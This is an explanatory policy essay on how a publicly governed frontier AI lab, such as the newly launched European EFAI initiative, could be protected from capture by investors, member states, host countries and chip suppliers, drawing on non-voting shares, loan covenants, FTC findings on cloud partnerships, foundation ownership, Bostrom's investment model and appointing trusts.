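# Whether a publicly governed frontier AI lab could be insulated from capture by its funders and member states

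## What a publicly governed AI lab is and how it could be captured

A publicly governed AI lab is an AI developer in which states, citizens, or bodies they appoint make the highest-level decisions. The lab can have any funders, and pension funds and technology companies could supply most of its money, as long as they could not outvote or dismiss the public decision-makers. Most proposals focus on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

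Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead the field today. Their directors and shareholders make the final decisions, and governments influence them from outside through laws, contracts and export rules. A national lab, such as the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, answers to a single government. In a jointly governed lab, several governments help run the organisation from within, but they contribute unequally. One may provide a third of the budget while another provides little beyond its formal support.

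On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched a first project along these lines, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), together with the European Commission, the EU's executive. According to *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), a release from the French presidency, the initiative pools public computing capacity and private investment to create a research lab. This mix raises the old worry that whoever pays for the lab will control it. The same worry applies to the country that houses the machines and the company that sells the chips. Insulation is any rule or arrangement that stops a party from using money, territory or supplies to gain control of the lab.

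### Why states would build AI together

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for a joint lab. The memo, which has 29 authors and is hosted by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is addressed to "AI bridge powers", countries that have researchers, data and computing capacity but not enough of them to stay at the frontier alone. It reports that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%.

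Their economic argument is based on the difference between training a model and running it. The cost of running a model grows with the number of users, so each country can pay its own share. Training costs the same however many people use the result, so a group of countries can split one large bill. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of a leading computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. They take one expensive system from 2025 and multiply by the historical growth rate, 2.4-fold a year for runs and 1.9-fold for clusters, and they advise caution about the results. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative*, a commentary by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, puts the growth in the cost of developing a frontier model higher, at 3.5-fold a year. Such growth also affects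 governance, because a lab whose costs double or triple every year has to go back to its funders every year, and they can ask for something each time.

A state without its own frontier model also faces a choice between what Abecassis and colleagues call dependency and weakness. It can buy American or Chinese systems, in which case the supplier's government may copy sensitive data, degrade the service, hold back the strongest models or cut off access. Or it can limit its use of such systems and fall behind economically and militarily. Abecassis and colleagues add that the problem is worse inside government, because citizens cannot opt out of dealing with the tax office in the way that a firm can change its supplier.

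At least for now, states have the cheaper option of adopting open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model. The memo concedes that some open models nearly match closed ones in certain capabilities, with a lag of about three months, although its comparison of national strategies puts the lag at more than six. It objects that licences can forbid important uses (Meta's licence for its Llama models rules out most military ones) and that security agencies will press developers to stop publishing weights once models become dangerous enough. The second objection is stronger, but it is a forecast. If governments keep tolerating the release of strong models, a joint lab becomes considerably less urgent.

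The last reason is safety. CFG argues that a public-private non-profit would escape some of the commercial and geopolitical pressure to "release or perish". Abecassis and colleagues make a similar point about short-term profit, and suggest that members with differing strategic interests would find it harder to agree to withhold the technology from everyone else. But a new frontier lab would also add a competitor to the race that worries its founders. The memo expresses the hope that the lab would compete on responsibility and so lead the others to do the same.

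Some of these reasons depend on insulation more than others. A lab secretly run by one party would still share costs among its members. But it would do little to reduce dependence, since the other members would have replaced a foreign supplier with a dominant partner. The safety argument would fail the first time that partner wanted an early release.

### Capture and legitimate control

Capture is the sustained steering of an organisation toward one party's interests and against the purpose in its charter. Under this definition, a member state that proposes a research programme, argues for it and wins the vote has not captured the lab, even if its own universities gain the most. A funder that insists on audited accounts has not captured it either, and the same is true of a host government that enforces its fire code.

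A usable test of capture is whether one party can regularly obtain decisions that the charter forbids or that most other members reject. Suppose a lab has seven members with one vote each, and one member pays 40% of the budget. The other six vote to publish a safety evaluation. The large funder votes against, then signals that its next payment may be late, and the board reverses its decision. One such reversal is hard bargaining, but if the same thing happens with the next four evaluations, the funder has captured that part of the lab's work, even though nobody changed or broke the voting rule.

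The test has to include both the charter's prohibitions and the members' objections. If all seven states agree to turn a civilian lab over to weapons research, no majority objects, so only the charter's prohibition shows that the lab has been captured. But a charter that promises to serve "the global public interest" prohibits almost nothing specific, so the other members' objections are the only evidence of capture.

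Vetoes are hard to classify. If the charter requires unanimity before the lab releases model weights, a member that refuses once is lawfully using a power that every member granted. But a member that repeatedly trades its consent for unrelated favours obtains a series of decisions that the others would have voted down. Amendments are even harder to classify, because a party that can rewrite the charter never needs to break it. The first branch of the test is therefore only as strict as the rule for amending the charter.

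Capture can also happen through self-censorship. Staff learn what the largest funder dislikes and stop proposing it, and after a few years the minutes show only agreement. Anyone applying the test would have to look at proposals that never reached a vote, and at whether the lab's priorities shift in the months before a funding round.

Most of the proposed safeguards rely on a distinction in company law between control rights and cash-flow rights. Control rights are the power to vote, appoint, veto or dismiss, and cash-flow rights are the claim to a share of profits or sale proceeds. An ordinary share carries both, so an investor with a tenth of the shares gets a tenth of the votes and a tenth of the dividends. A non-voting share carries the claim to money but not the ordinary vote. If private investors held non-voting shares, they could put up 60% of a lab's capital and collect 60% of its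 profits while the states, with 40%, held every vote. The public would then formally control the lab, but whether it kept control would depend on what else the investors held.

States often want benefits such as licences, computing time or early use of a model rather than dividends. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that members' licensing rights and access could depend on the size of their contributions, following the example of CERN, the European physics laboratory. Votes need not be allocated in the same way.

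### Six channels of influence

Influence over a lab can run through votes, money, appointments, territory, supplies and the information that staff hold.

Votes are the visible way to influence the lab. Under weighted voting, members have unequal numbers of votes, often in proportion to what they pay. The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed one voting scheme for an international AI project. A party without a majority can still have influence if it holds a blocking minority, which is enough votes to stop a decision but not to pass one. It can then make the others negotiate over every item that needs its consent.

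Control over appointments takes longer to have an effect than control over board votes, but it influences more decisions. A funder or member state that chooses the chief executive does not need to win the board's vote on a particular model release, because the chief executive will make hundreds of smaller decisions before the board considers it. The power to dismiss may matter more than the power to appoint, because a chief executive whom a government can dismiss at will is less free to disappoint it than one with a secure fixed term.

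A funder with no vote can still influence the lab by threatening to withdraw its money. The threat is effective when the lab cannot replace the money quickly and the funder can do without the lab. Rules can weaken this threat. For example, assessed contributions, which members owe under a formula, are harder to use as leverage than voluntary ones. Earmarking increases a funder's influence, because a funder that gives money only for purposes it names sets the research agenda without having to persuade anyone.

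The host state is the country where the lab's staff, computers or model weights are located. Its courts can issue orders and its border officials can refuse visas, regardless of the lab's charter. In an emergency, its police could enter the data centre. This is a more serious problem for an AI lab than for a particle accelerator, because the lab's most valuable asset is a set of files that someone can copy.

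The lab's charter has even less control over suppliers, because they are not members and have no votes for it to restrict. In a note on what "sufficient computing power" involves, Abecassis and colleagues write that in practice it "means U.S.-produced GPUs", the processors on which developers train AI models. Europe's planned AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres, will still rely on American chips, as Stan reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (2026). Abecassis and colleagues accept renting foreign computing capacity as a way to begin, but want the lab to grow out of it. Renting adds further risks: the provider might see data and algorithms, plant vulnerabilities, manipulate the model's behaviour, or cut the lab off if relations between governments sour.

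The sixth channel of capture is the staff. Board members rely on what engineers tell them, and perhaps a few dozen people will understand what a new model can do. Those people choose which tests to run and which results to highlight. If some of them are on loan from a company or a ministry, their home employer learns what the lab knows and gains influence over what the board hears.

A safeguard that blocks one means of influence tends to make the others more valuable. An investor without votes has more reason to bargain over the next payment, and a member state outvoted on the budget may try to influence appointments instead.

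### From a $15 billion plan to a European launch

The Global Public Benefit AI Lab is the most commercial of the designs and the most explicit about its investors. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's undated prospectus of the same name, which seems to come from the first half of 2024, describes a consortium of states and AI companies under a new intergovernmental organisation. The member states would manage the whole project "democratically". The lab would need at least $15 billion to start, most of it from project finance, in which lenders and investors expect repayment from the project's own revenue. Sovereign wealth funds, pension funds and private financiers would provide the capital. The lab would earn its income from licences, leased infrastructure, services and compliance certificates, and states and client firms would sign purchase agreements in advance to reassure the lenders. Participating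 AI companies would contribute staff and intellectual property in return for a share of revenue and permanent access to the lab's technology.

The main text of the prospectus covers protection against investors in one sentence, which promises to limit undue influence "via various mechanisms, including non-voting shares". It does not specify how much of the capital would take that form, what the other mechanisms are, or what lenders could demand in a loan contract. The prospectus's fact sheet conflicts with the promise by offering early investors "decision-making influence". That phrase may be only loose salesmanship, aimed at people who might invest between $50,000 and $300,000 at the earliest stage. But an investor who took it literally would expect a control right, which non-voting shares are meant to withhold.

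The offer to founders bears more directly on capture. The first seven AI labs and states to join would receive "considerable, but temporary" advantages in money and decision-making, although the same prospectus invites all states and firms to take part on an equal footing. (The wording leaves it unclear whether seven is the total or the number of each kind.) There is a fair argument for the offer, since joining an organisation that does not yet exist is a gamble and somebody has to move first. But founding members choose the first director and site and write the voting rules that later members inherit, so even a privilege that lapses after five years can have permanent effects. The prospectus also sets no end date for the advantages, and if the founders' extra power covered that question, they could vote to keep it. AI companies could hold these advantages too, which would give private firms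 a share in the control of a lab meant to be publicly governed.

Some of the commercial terms could also make capture easier. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative wants the partnership terms to maximise the potential for steady growth in the participating companies' market valuation, which is an odd aim for a body whose mission is the global public interest. It also expects the lab's funding needs to grow five- to tenfold a year unless much more efficient AI designs appear. On that assumption, $15 billion would become $75–150 billion in the second year. The Oxford memo and CFG give far lower growth rates, and the Initiative's prospectus projects financial independence within three to four years. Still, if the Initiative's estimate were right, the lab would need enormous sums while the early funders held their special powers.

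The plan offers more on supplies. It aims for "mutual dependency", in which the lab and its members hold something the superpowers need, so that neither side can cut the other off without harming itself. One way to achieve this is to recruit states that host designers of advanced chips or makers of rare chip-making equipment. That could protect the lab against an outside supplier, but it would bring the supply channel inside the membership, because such a state could threaten its partners with the same shortage. To address the information channel, the plan proposes "translucent oversight", in which selected state delegates and independent researchers would inspect critical code in confidence, much as parliamentary committees review secret intelligence work.

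The prospectus also allows that the new organisation might decide to relax its safety requirements against loss of control, or even release a superintelligence on purpose, if members came to think this best for humanity. Such a decision would follow "wide participation and pondering", but the prospectus gives no rule for making it, such as a required majority or waiting period, even though it would be the organisation's most consequential decision. The project was at an early stage when the prospectus was written. The prospectus reports consultations with the UN missions of four African and South American states and talks with three of the five leading AI labs, but names no state that had joined.

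The Oxford memo is more cautious and gives less detail about control. It proposes a partnership with a few core facilities, fewer than the number of members, because researchers and computers benefit from being close together. Members could contribute money, computing capacity, data or talent. The memo calls for rapid decisions, oversight by member states and "operational autonomy for appointed leadership". It leaves the founding members to decide the voting rule, how leaders are appointed and the rights of any private investors, which is defensible for a memo meant to bring governments into negotiations.

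Abecassis and colleagues want to avoid the long consensus processes that have slowed some earlier international projects, and CFG also advises moving away from consensus. But the vetoes that slow a lab down often also stop a large member from running it. Concentrating the work in a few places has a similar drawback, since only the countries that get the core facilities become host states. CFG's own design, in *Building CERN for AI*, adds two expert boards and keeps ultimate control with the member countries.

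The memo also relied on five gigafactories, each with more than 100,000 specialised chips, being ready by 2027. That date now looks optimistic, because the call for bids opened only in July 2026 and, according to Stan, about €1 billion of a planned €30 billion had been committed. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports the Commission's estimate that each centre will need at least €4–5 billion, and quotes the tender's preference for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model". A public lab that trained its models there could end up renting its computing power from a private consortium.

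EFAI is much smaller than either design. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) describes a non-profit lab that combines public computing time with €800 million of private commitments over five years. Paperjam's *IA*, from the Luxembourg business press, reports more than €800 million of private money and an expected start in 2027, with each state's exact commitment still to be fixed. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports a start in the second quarter of 2027 and initial funding of over €1 billion. The value of the public computing time may explain the higher figure.

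Spread evenly, €800 million comes to €160 million a year, a small fraction of the $2.8 billion that the Oxford memo projects for a single leading training run in 2027. The planned computing power also looks modest, though the figure for it is shaky. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), a summary that AI agents wrote from a French news report, mentions 100 million GPU-hours a year, which equals roughly 11,400 processors running continuously. The European Parliament (2025) considered that even Europe's most advanced existing type of AI centre, with up to 25,000 processors, would allow only "middle-range" models. EFAI may not need to match the leaders, since the same summary describes its task as studying new kinds of AI architecture, where a good idea can count for more than scale. If one of those ideas works, however, the lab will need far more money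 to develop it, and whoever can supply that money will have leverage over the lab.

How EFAI will make decisions is still unclear. No statutes, voting rule, list of board members or terms for the private investors had turned up by 5 December 2026, three days after the launch, though such documents may exist. Until they appear, it is impossible to tell whether EFAI meets the definition of a publicly governed lab. EFAI does have an advisory committee, and Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) names Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, as a member. An advisory committee can be ignored, so its membership reveals little about who controls EFAI.

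The largest gap concerns what the private backers receive. A non-profit has no profits to distribute, so they lack the usual cash-flow rights, and some of the €800 million may simply be philanthropy. An earlier plan suggests that they could instead benefit from spin-outs, new companies that would bring the lab's research to market. France, Germany and the Commission had been preparing a European Frontier AI Initiative, apparently EFAI's forerunner, though this is unconfirmed. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*, reported that the initiative was meant to do pre-commercial research and enable such spin-outs. Its funding, location and leadership were then undecided. CFG likewise described a plan to hand over "incubated champions" once private capital could take over. If EFAI's backers had first claim on such companies, they could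 profit from the lab without owning any part of it. Capture would then appear as a research agenda that drifts toward whatever investors can sell, even though public bodies keep every board vote.

The order of events may matter as much as the final statute. The amount of private funding is already public, but the seven governments still have to agree on what each will contribute before work starts in 2027. A government that pledges a large sum can ask to host the lab or choose its first director before any statute sets out who may refuse.

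## Non-voting shares and other ways to take money without giving votes

EFAI's private backers may be donors who want nothing in return. A lab that needs ten times as much money is unlikely to raise €8 billion in gifts, so it will have to offer investors something. The simplest option is non-voting shares.

### How a company separates money from votes

A company creates its classes of shares in its charter. For each class, the founders set the votes per share, the claim on dividends, the priority for payment if someone buys or liquidates the company, and any right to convert into another class. In a publicly governed lab, the states would first take all the voting shares, then use their votes to create a non-voting class, which investors would buy under a separate agreement.

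Non-voting shareholders still receive any dividends the board declares. A board appointed by states may prefer to spend the profits on research, so investors often insist on a preferred dividend, which the company must pay before any other dividend. Non-voting shareholders also get their share of the price if someone buys the lab, and of whatever remains if it closes. Company law entitles them to annual accounts, and investors of this size usually also negotiate for monthly figures and budgets.

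In most countries, holders of non-voting shares also keep a vote on changes to the rights of their class. In Britain, such a change normally needs the consent of three-quarters of the class, so if investors hold €8 billion of non-voting shares, anyone with slightly more than €2 billion of them can block it. However, a new class that ranks ahead of the old one makes the old shares less valuable without changing their terms, and courts in England and in Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, have generally not required a class vote for that. Investors therefore ask for a contractual veto over senior shares.

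National law can also undo the separation of money from votes. A German stock corporation may issue non-voting preference shares only up to half of its share capital. If it misses the preferred dividend and does not pay the arrears the next year, the holders gain votes until it has paid. A lab that loses money for its first five years could therefore have to give votes to its non-voting investors when it is weakest. A German private limited company, the form that the engineering group Bosch uses, gives its founders more freedom, so the choice of legal form could decide who controls the lab in its third year.

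### Loans, revenue shares and capped returns

The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative prefers project finance, which usually runs through a company that owns nothing but the project. The company's lenders get no shares or votes. They protect themselves with covenants, which are promises in the loan contract about what the borrower will and will not do.

Suppose the lab borrows €8 billion over ten years at 7% interest. It then owes about €1.14 billion a year. To allow for a bad year, a loan covenant might require the lab to have 1.3 times that sum, about €1.48 billion, available each year after running costs. If it falls short, it has to stop payments to its owners. If it then defaults, the lenders can replace the managers or take the assets that secure the loan. Those assets would be the road and its income in the case of a toll road, and might be the computers in the case of an AI lab. A lender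 that also obtained a claim on the model weights could end up owning the lab's most dangerous asset.

Revenue-sharing contracts are simpler. An investor might pay €8 billion for 20% of the lab's sales until it has received €16 billion, which would take eight years if sales were €10 billion a year. These contracts involve no shares, so even a non-profit such as EFAI could sign one. But the investor takes its part before the lab has paid its costs, which is a strain on a lab that is losing money. The investor also gains from every sale, including sales of a model that the safety staff would rather hold back.

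Another option is to cap the investor's profits at a fixed multiple of its investment, with anything above that going to the lab's mission. A cap protects the public's share of a very large success, but it does much less to change what the investor wants before the cap is reached. With a cap of ten times the investment, an investor who put in €8 billion has no reason to care about the limit until the lab has paid it €80 billion.

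### The next funding round

All of these arrangements look secure on the day the money arrives. The harder test comes when it runs out.

Suppose a lab raises €10 billion. States provide €2 billion and hold every vote, while non-voting investors provide €8 billion and own 80% of the cash flow. After a year of spending evenly at about €480 million a month, the lab has about €4.3 billion left, enough for nine months, and needs another €6 billion. The new money would cover roughly another year at that rate, or about six months if costs doubled.

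The price of the new shares determines how much future profit the lab must give away. In the table, the new investors are assumed to take non-voting shares too. They value the lab at the €10 billion it originally raised in one case, and at €4 billion in the other because they know about the nine months.

| | Before | After, lab valued at €10 billion | After, lab valued at €4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
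| States' share of cash flow | 20% | 12.5% | 8% |
| First investors' share | 80% | 50% | 32% |
| New investors' share | – | 37.5% | 60% |
| States' share of votes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The bottom row never changes, which is the point of non-voting shares. But the first investors are the obvious people to ask for the €6 billion, since they already know the accounts. If they supply all of it, they will own 87.5% or 92% of the cash flow, and before they pay they can ask for almost anything:

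- payment in four instalments of €1.5 billion, each due only after the lab has released a product or met a sales target;
- the right to get back twice their new money before anyone else receives a cent from a sale;
- a veto over the budget, the choice of chief executive and the entry of any other investor;
- conversion of their shares into voting shares if the lab's cash falls below six months' spending.

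A charter can prohibit the conversion of non-voting shares into voting shares, but it is much harder to prohibit funding in instalments. A funder can get the same effect by promising €1.5 billion now and saying it will decide on the rest later.

Demands like these are ordinary in venture capital. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, describe what often happens in a "down round", when a struggling start-up sells new shares at a lower valuation. To attract new investors, the existing ones may have to give up their preferred shares, accept a smaller stake, or make way for a board that the newcomers control. In one case they cite, from before the AI boom, venture investors ended up owning most of the software company NetScaler, while its founder had 3%. The states in a public lab would be in the founder's position, except that they can refuse to give up their votes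 and let the lab close.

The investors' bargaining power depends on each side's alternatives. The seven states could pay the €6 billion themselves, but each would have to find about €860 million within a few months, outside the normal budget cycle. They could also look for another investor, unless the existing ones have a contractual veto over senior shares and use it. The investors already have €8 billion in the lab and could lose most of it if the lab fails, which should make a pension fund fairly willing to compromise. A technology company is harder to bargain with, because it could hire the failed lab's staff and perhaps buy its models cheaply.

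OpenAI shows that funders can renegotiate even the basic terms of their investment. Its early investors accepted capped returns. When it raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, Reuters reported that the investors could ask for their money back if the company did not change its structure within two years. In 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank made part of a much larger commitment depend on a restructuring by the end of the year. That October, OpenAI replaced the capped interests with ordinary stock. OpenAI's managers also wanted the change, so investor pressure was only part of the reason for it. But the cap ended once OpenAI needed sums that investors would not supply on the old terms.

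A lab could reduce the pressure by raising money early. If its charter required it to hold enough cash for 18 months at all times, it would never have to negotiate with nine months left. But at spending of €480 million a month, the reserve would be about €8.6 billion, nearly all of the first round, leaving little to spend on AI.

### What cloud companies obtained besides shares

Investors can also negotiate for influence when a company is healthy. Protective provisions list decisions that need the investors' consent, such as selling the company or taking on debt. A board observer attends meetings and reads the papers without voting. Exclusivity clauses restrict whom the company may buy from or sell to, and spending commitments require it to spend part of the investment on the investor's own products.

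The best evidence on how such rights work in frontier AI comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency, which can order companies to hand over internal documents. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examines Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. When it was published in January 2025, Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion, Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic were reportedly non-voting, which makes their partnerships the closest existing test of non-voting shares at this scale.

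FTC staff found that at least one partnership gave the cloud company's executives a chance to advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft held an observer's seat on OpenAI's board until 2024, when it gave the seat up amid scrutiny from competition authorities, but it continued to receive information afterwards. One director sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

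The commercial terms may have mattered more. In at least one case, the developer effectively could not release a new model on its own before launching it through its cloud partner, or offer its direct customers a substantially better model than the partner's customers got. In a public lab, such a sales clause would limit a decision that the states' votes were supposed to settle. For example, a board that wanted to give a new model to a few hospitals for six months before selling it more widely might be unable to, because the lab had already promised the model to a cloud company.

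Spending commitments tied the developers more closely to the cloud companies. According to public reports that FTC staff collected, Anthropic had agreed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud services, more than Google had invested. It had also agreed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon, not counting any commitment that came with Amazon's second $4 billion investment. One cloud company noted internally that its risk was limited because it could resell the computers or use them itself if the developer ran out of money. The developer knows that an investor in that position would lose much less from a failed negotiation than a pension fund would.

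Information also passed between the partners. At least one arrangement let employees work inside the partner's teams, and one company described embedded staff as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. Several partnerships gave the cloud company access to core technology. One cloud company regarded its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models could compete, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, claimed in November 2023 that if OpenAI vanished, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". An investor with such rights can leave the partnership and keep using the technology.

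These findings show that the rights existed, but not that anyone used them to override a developer. The FTC staff wrote that use of the consultation rights varied, and they did not judge whether any company had broken the law. They redacted many passages and often wrote "at least one partnership" without naming it, so outsiders cannot match most of the rights to a particular company. The companies' submissions also stopped in September 2024.

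Microsoft has since given up some of its exclusivity with OpenAI but secured a larger spending commitment. In January 2025, it gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive provider of new computing capacity in return for a right of first refusal, which it dropped in October 2025. It received about 27% of the restructured company, kept rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032, and obtained OpenAI's commitment to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. *The New York Times* reported in March 2025, citing court filings, that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, could not own more than 15%, and had no votes, board seats or observer rights. A large technology company is unlikely to accept much stricter limits on its stake, but Google was still one of Anthropic's main suppliers of computing power.

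A public lab's charter could bar investors from also being its suppliers, or limit how much the lab may buy from any of them. It could also prohibit exclusivity and require the board to publish every side agreement. These rules would shrink the pool of investors, since cloud companies are among the few with both the money and a commercial reason to invest this much.

### Foundations that have kept control for generations

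Some large companies have separated money from votes for decades and prospered. Many are in Denmark and Germany, where industrial foundations (non-profit bodies that control a business) are common. The newer term "steward-owned" covers these companies and any others whose votes stay with people responsible for the company's purpose, regardless of who receives the profits.

| Company | Holder of most votes | Its share of capital | Its share of votes |
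|---|---|---|---|
| Bosch | Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, a partnership of trustees | almost none | about 93% |
| Novo Nordisk | Novo Nordisk Foundation, through a holding company | about 28% | about 77% |
| Carlsberg | Carlsberg Foundation | about 30% | about 75% |

Bosch has the most extreme separation of capital from votes, but it is a poor model for private investment. About 94% of its capital, with no votes, belongs to a charity, the Robert Bosch Stiftung, which has no investors of its own demanding a return. Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company, is closer to the case of a public lab because outside shareholders own about 72% of its capital. In October 2025 the company's chair and the other independent directors announced that they would leave after a dispute with its controlling foundation over the make-up of the board. The foundation's chair took over as chair of the company. The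 outside shareholders could not stop the foundation, even though the share price had fallen heavily by then. This shows that the foundation's votes kept it in control, but not whether it used them well.

The comparative research on foundation ownership is mostly favourable. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn, 2018) found that Danish foundation-owned companies survived longer, borrowed less and replaced their managers less often than other companies. A widely repeated figure from the Danish research is that about 60% of foundation-owned companies last 40 years, against roughly 10% of others. The advantage in profitability is smaller. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) found that listed Danish companies under foundation control did no worse than the rest. This is notable because standard theory predicts that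 managers without profit-seeking owners will waste money.

But founders usually choose to donate companies that are already profitable, and these can grow from their own earnings. They seldom need outside capital, so outsiders seldom get the chance to demand something in return for it. The low borrowing that Thomsen and colleagues found fits this explanation. Selection may also occur over time, since a company that outgrows its foundation's means may have to give up foundation control, and it then drops out of the group that researchers count as successful.

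Carlsberg is a company of this kind that did need a lot of money. Its foundation's charter once required the foundation to own a majority of the brewer's capital. In 2007 the foundation lowered that minimum to a quarter but kept the requirement to hold a majority of votes. The next year Carlsberg sold about 30 billion kroner of new shares to pay for its part of the brewer Scottish & Newcastle, and the foundation's stake fell to about 30%. The foundation kept control because investors were glad to buy low-vote shares in a profitable brewery.

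A frontier lab would be raising money before it had such profits, and its earnings would have to more than double every year to keep up with the training costs that the Oxford memo projects. The foundations' record is good evidence that investors will accept shares with few or no votes, and that companies can be well run on those terms. It is much weaker evidence that a lab with nine months of cash could get the same terms. The comparison would fit better for a lab with modest costs, such as one that studied new architectures and never trained the largest models.

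### Bostrom's case for selling votes widely

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) starts from a different danger, that a government will seize a successful AI company. He proposes that one or more companies build artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most of what people can, and sell shares worldwide. Citizens, pension funds and rival governments could all invest, perhaps with a limit of 20% per country. The host government would regulate the company but promise not to nationalise it, impose confiscatory taxes or force foreigners to sell. Such a company would not be a publicly governed lab, because its shareholders would make the final decisions. Bostrom offers the model as an option to compare with others and says he does not hold it with great conviction.

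Widely held shares protect the company by giving powerful people a reason to defend it. A minister whose country's pension fund owns part of the lab has something to lose if the host government takes it over. Rival states can also buy a stake, which might make them a little less eager to race. Bostrom also proposes physical obstacles to seizure, such as placing data centres in several countries. Foreign governments could hold cryptographic keys, and the data centres would run only while enough of those governments kept sending signed messages. If nine countries held keys and at least four had to send messages, six would have to stop sending them to shut the system down.

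Bostrom also argues that share ownership is fairer than it looks. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to nearly 1, where one person has everything. Bostrom puts world share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, and an American state project at 0.96 even if every American had an equal part. When a fraction of the world's people hold equal parts and everyone else holds nothing, the coefficient is 1 minus that fraction, and Americans are 4.2% of the world's population. The same calculation gives 0.97 for EFAI, whose seven countries have about 3.3% of the world's population.

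The measure works better for money than for control, though. Each citizen of the seven countries has one vote for the government that sits on the lab's board. In a company, wealthier people can hold more votes, and by Bostrom's own figures the richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth. Many smaller investors would hold their shares through index funds, whose managers usually cast the votes.

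Bostrom's share classes could concentrate control further. As an illustration, he suggests classes with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share, and says the 1,000-vote shares could go to founders and other key parties. Suppose the company issues a billion shares with one vote, 10 million with ten and 2 million with a thousand. The holders of the 2 million shares would own 0.2% of the company and have about 65% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer both money and votes to be widely spread, but his model doesn't guarantee it. The 20% limit also restricts countries less than it appears to, because if only half of the other shareholders vote, a country with 20% of ordinary one-vote shares casts a third of the votes.

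The case for removing investors' votes holds up fairly well against Bostrom's plan, because most of the protection in that plan comes from investors' financial stake. A Norwegian pension fund would lose as much from a seizure of the lab if its shares carried no votes, so it would have the same reason to lobby against one. A public lab could therefore sell non-voting shares widely, keep its votes with the states and still gain influential defenders abroad. But outsiders would lose the say that Bostrom's plan gives them. Bostrom wants a rival government to have a peaceful way to influence how the technology develops, and a government that receives only dividends may well decide to build the technology itself.

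Wide ownership would also help somewhat in the next funding round, because thousands of small holders cannot easily organise a threat. But large private rounds usually have a lead investor, who sets the terms and, according to an industry guide that Fan and Nguyen cite, takes 30–80% of the round. In a €6 billion round, one investor would therefore provide €1.8–4.8 billion.

Listing non-voting shares on a stock exchange would open the round to more buyers. Bostrom estimates that compliance would cost around $100 million a year for a company worth hundreds of billions. He is more concerned about disclosing secrets to competitors and about activist investors. Without votes, activists could not replace the board, but they could still sell their shares, and a low share price would force the states to give up more of the lab the next time it needed money.

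## Trusts and foundations that appoint the board

Non-voting shares keep investors from electing a lab's directors, but somebody has to elect them. In a publicly governed lab, the member states could elect them directly, but each would probably want a director who looks after its own interests. A separate body could elect them instead, usually a trust or non-profit foundation that does not answer to investors and ideally has no financial stake in the lab. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried this. OpenAI's non-profit board fired the chief executive in 2023 but had to agree to reinstate him within five days.

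### How an appointing body works

The founders give a trust or foundation the right to elect and remove some or all of the directors, either by creating a special share or by naming the body in the charter. The directors have the usual duties, such as approving the budget and hiring or dismissing the chief executive. An investor who dislikes their decisions can complain, sell its shares or refuse to invest again, but it cannot replace them. The trustees stay out of daily business. They have influence mostly because the directors know the trustees can remove them.

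The people who run these trusts and foundations often choose their own successors. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, point out that only the board then controls the board, and that no shareholders can vote its members out or sue them. If a public lab's trust filled its own vacancies, it would also have no trustees appointed by states or citizens once the first ones had retired, so the lab would no longer be publicly governed in any strict sense.

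The states would therefore have to keep appointing the trustees, which brings back the influence the trust was meant to remove. Long terms can limit that influence. The European Central Bank's six executive board members serve for eight years and cannot serve twice, and only the EU's Court of Justice can remove them early, at the bank's own request. A lab with five trustees on staggered ten-year terms would have one vacancy every two years. If seven states took turns filling the vacancies, each would choose a trustee once in 14 years.

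Trustees also need a right to advance notice of certain decisions, and preferably someone at board meetings. If trustees learn of a risky model release from the newspapers, they can only punish the directors afterwards.

The hardest part of the design is deciding who may abolish the trust. If investors can do it with a simple vote, the trustees keep their positions only as long as investors want them to, but if nobody can, bad trustees may stay for decades. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports an argument by Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter that trustees whom nobody can remove may harm both the investors and the trustees' own cause.

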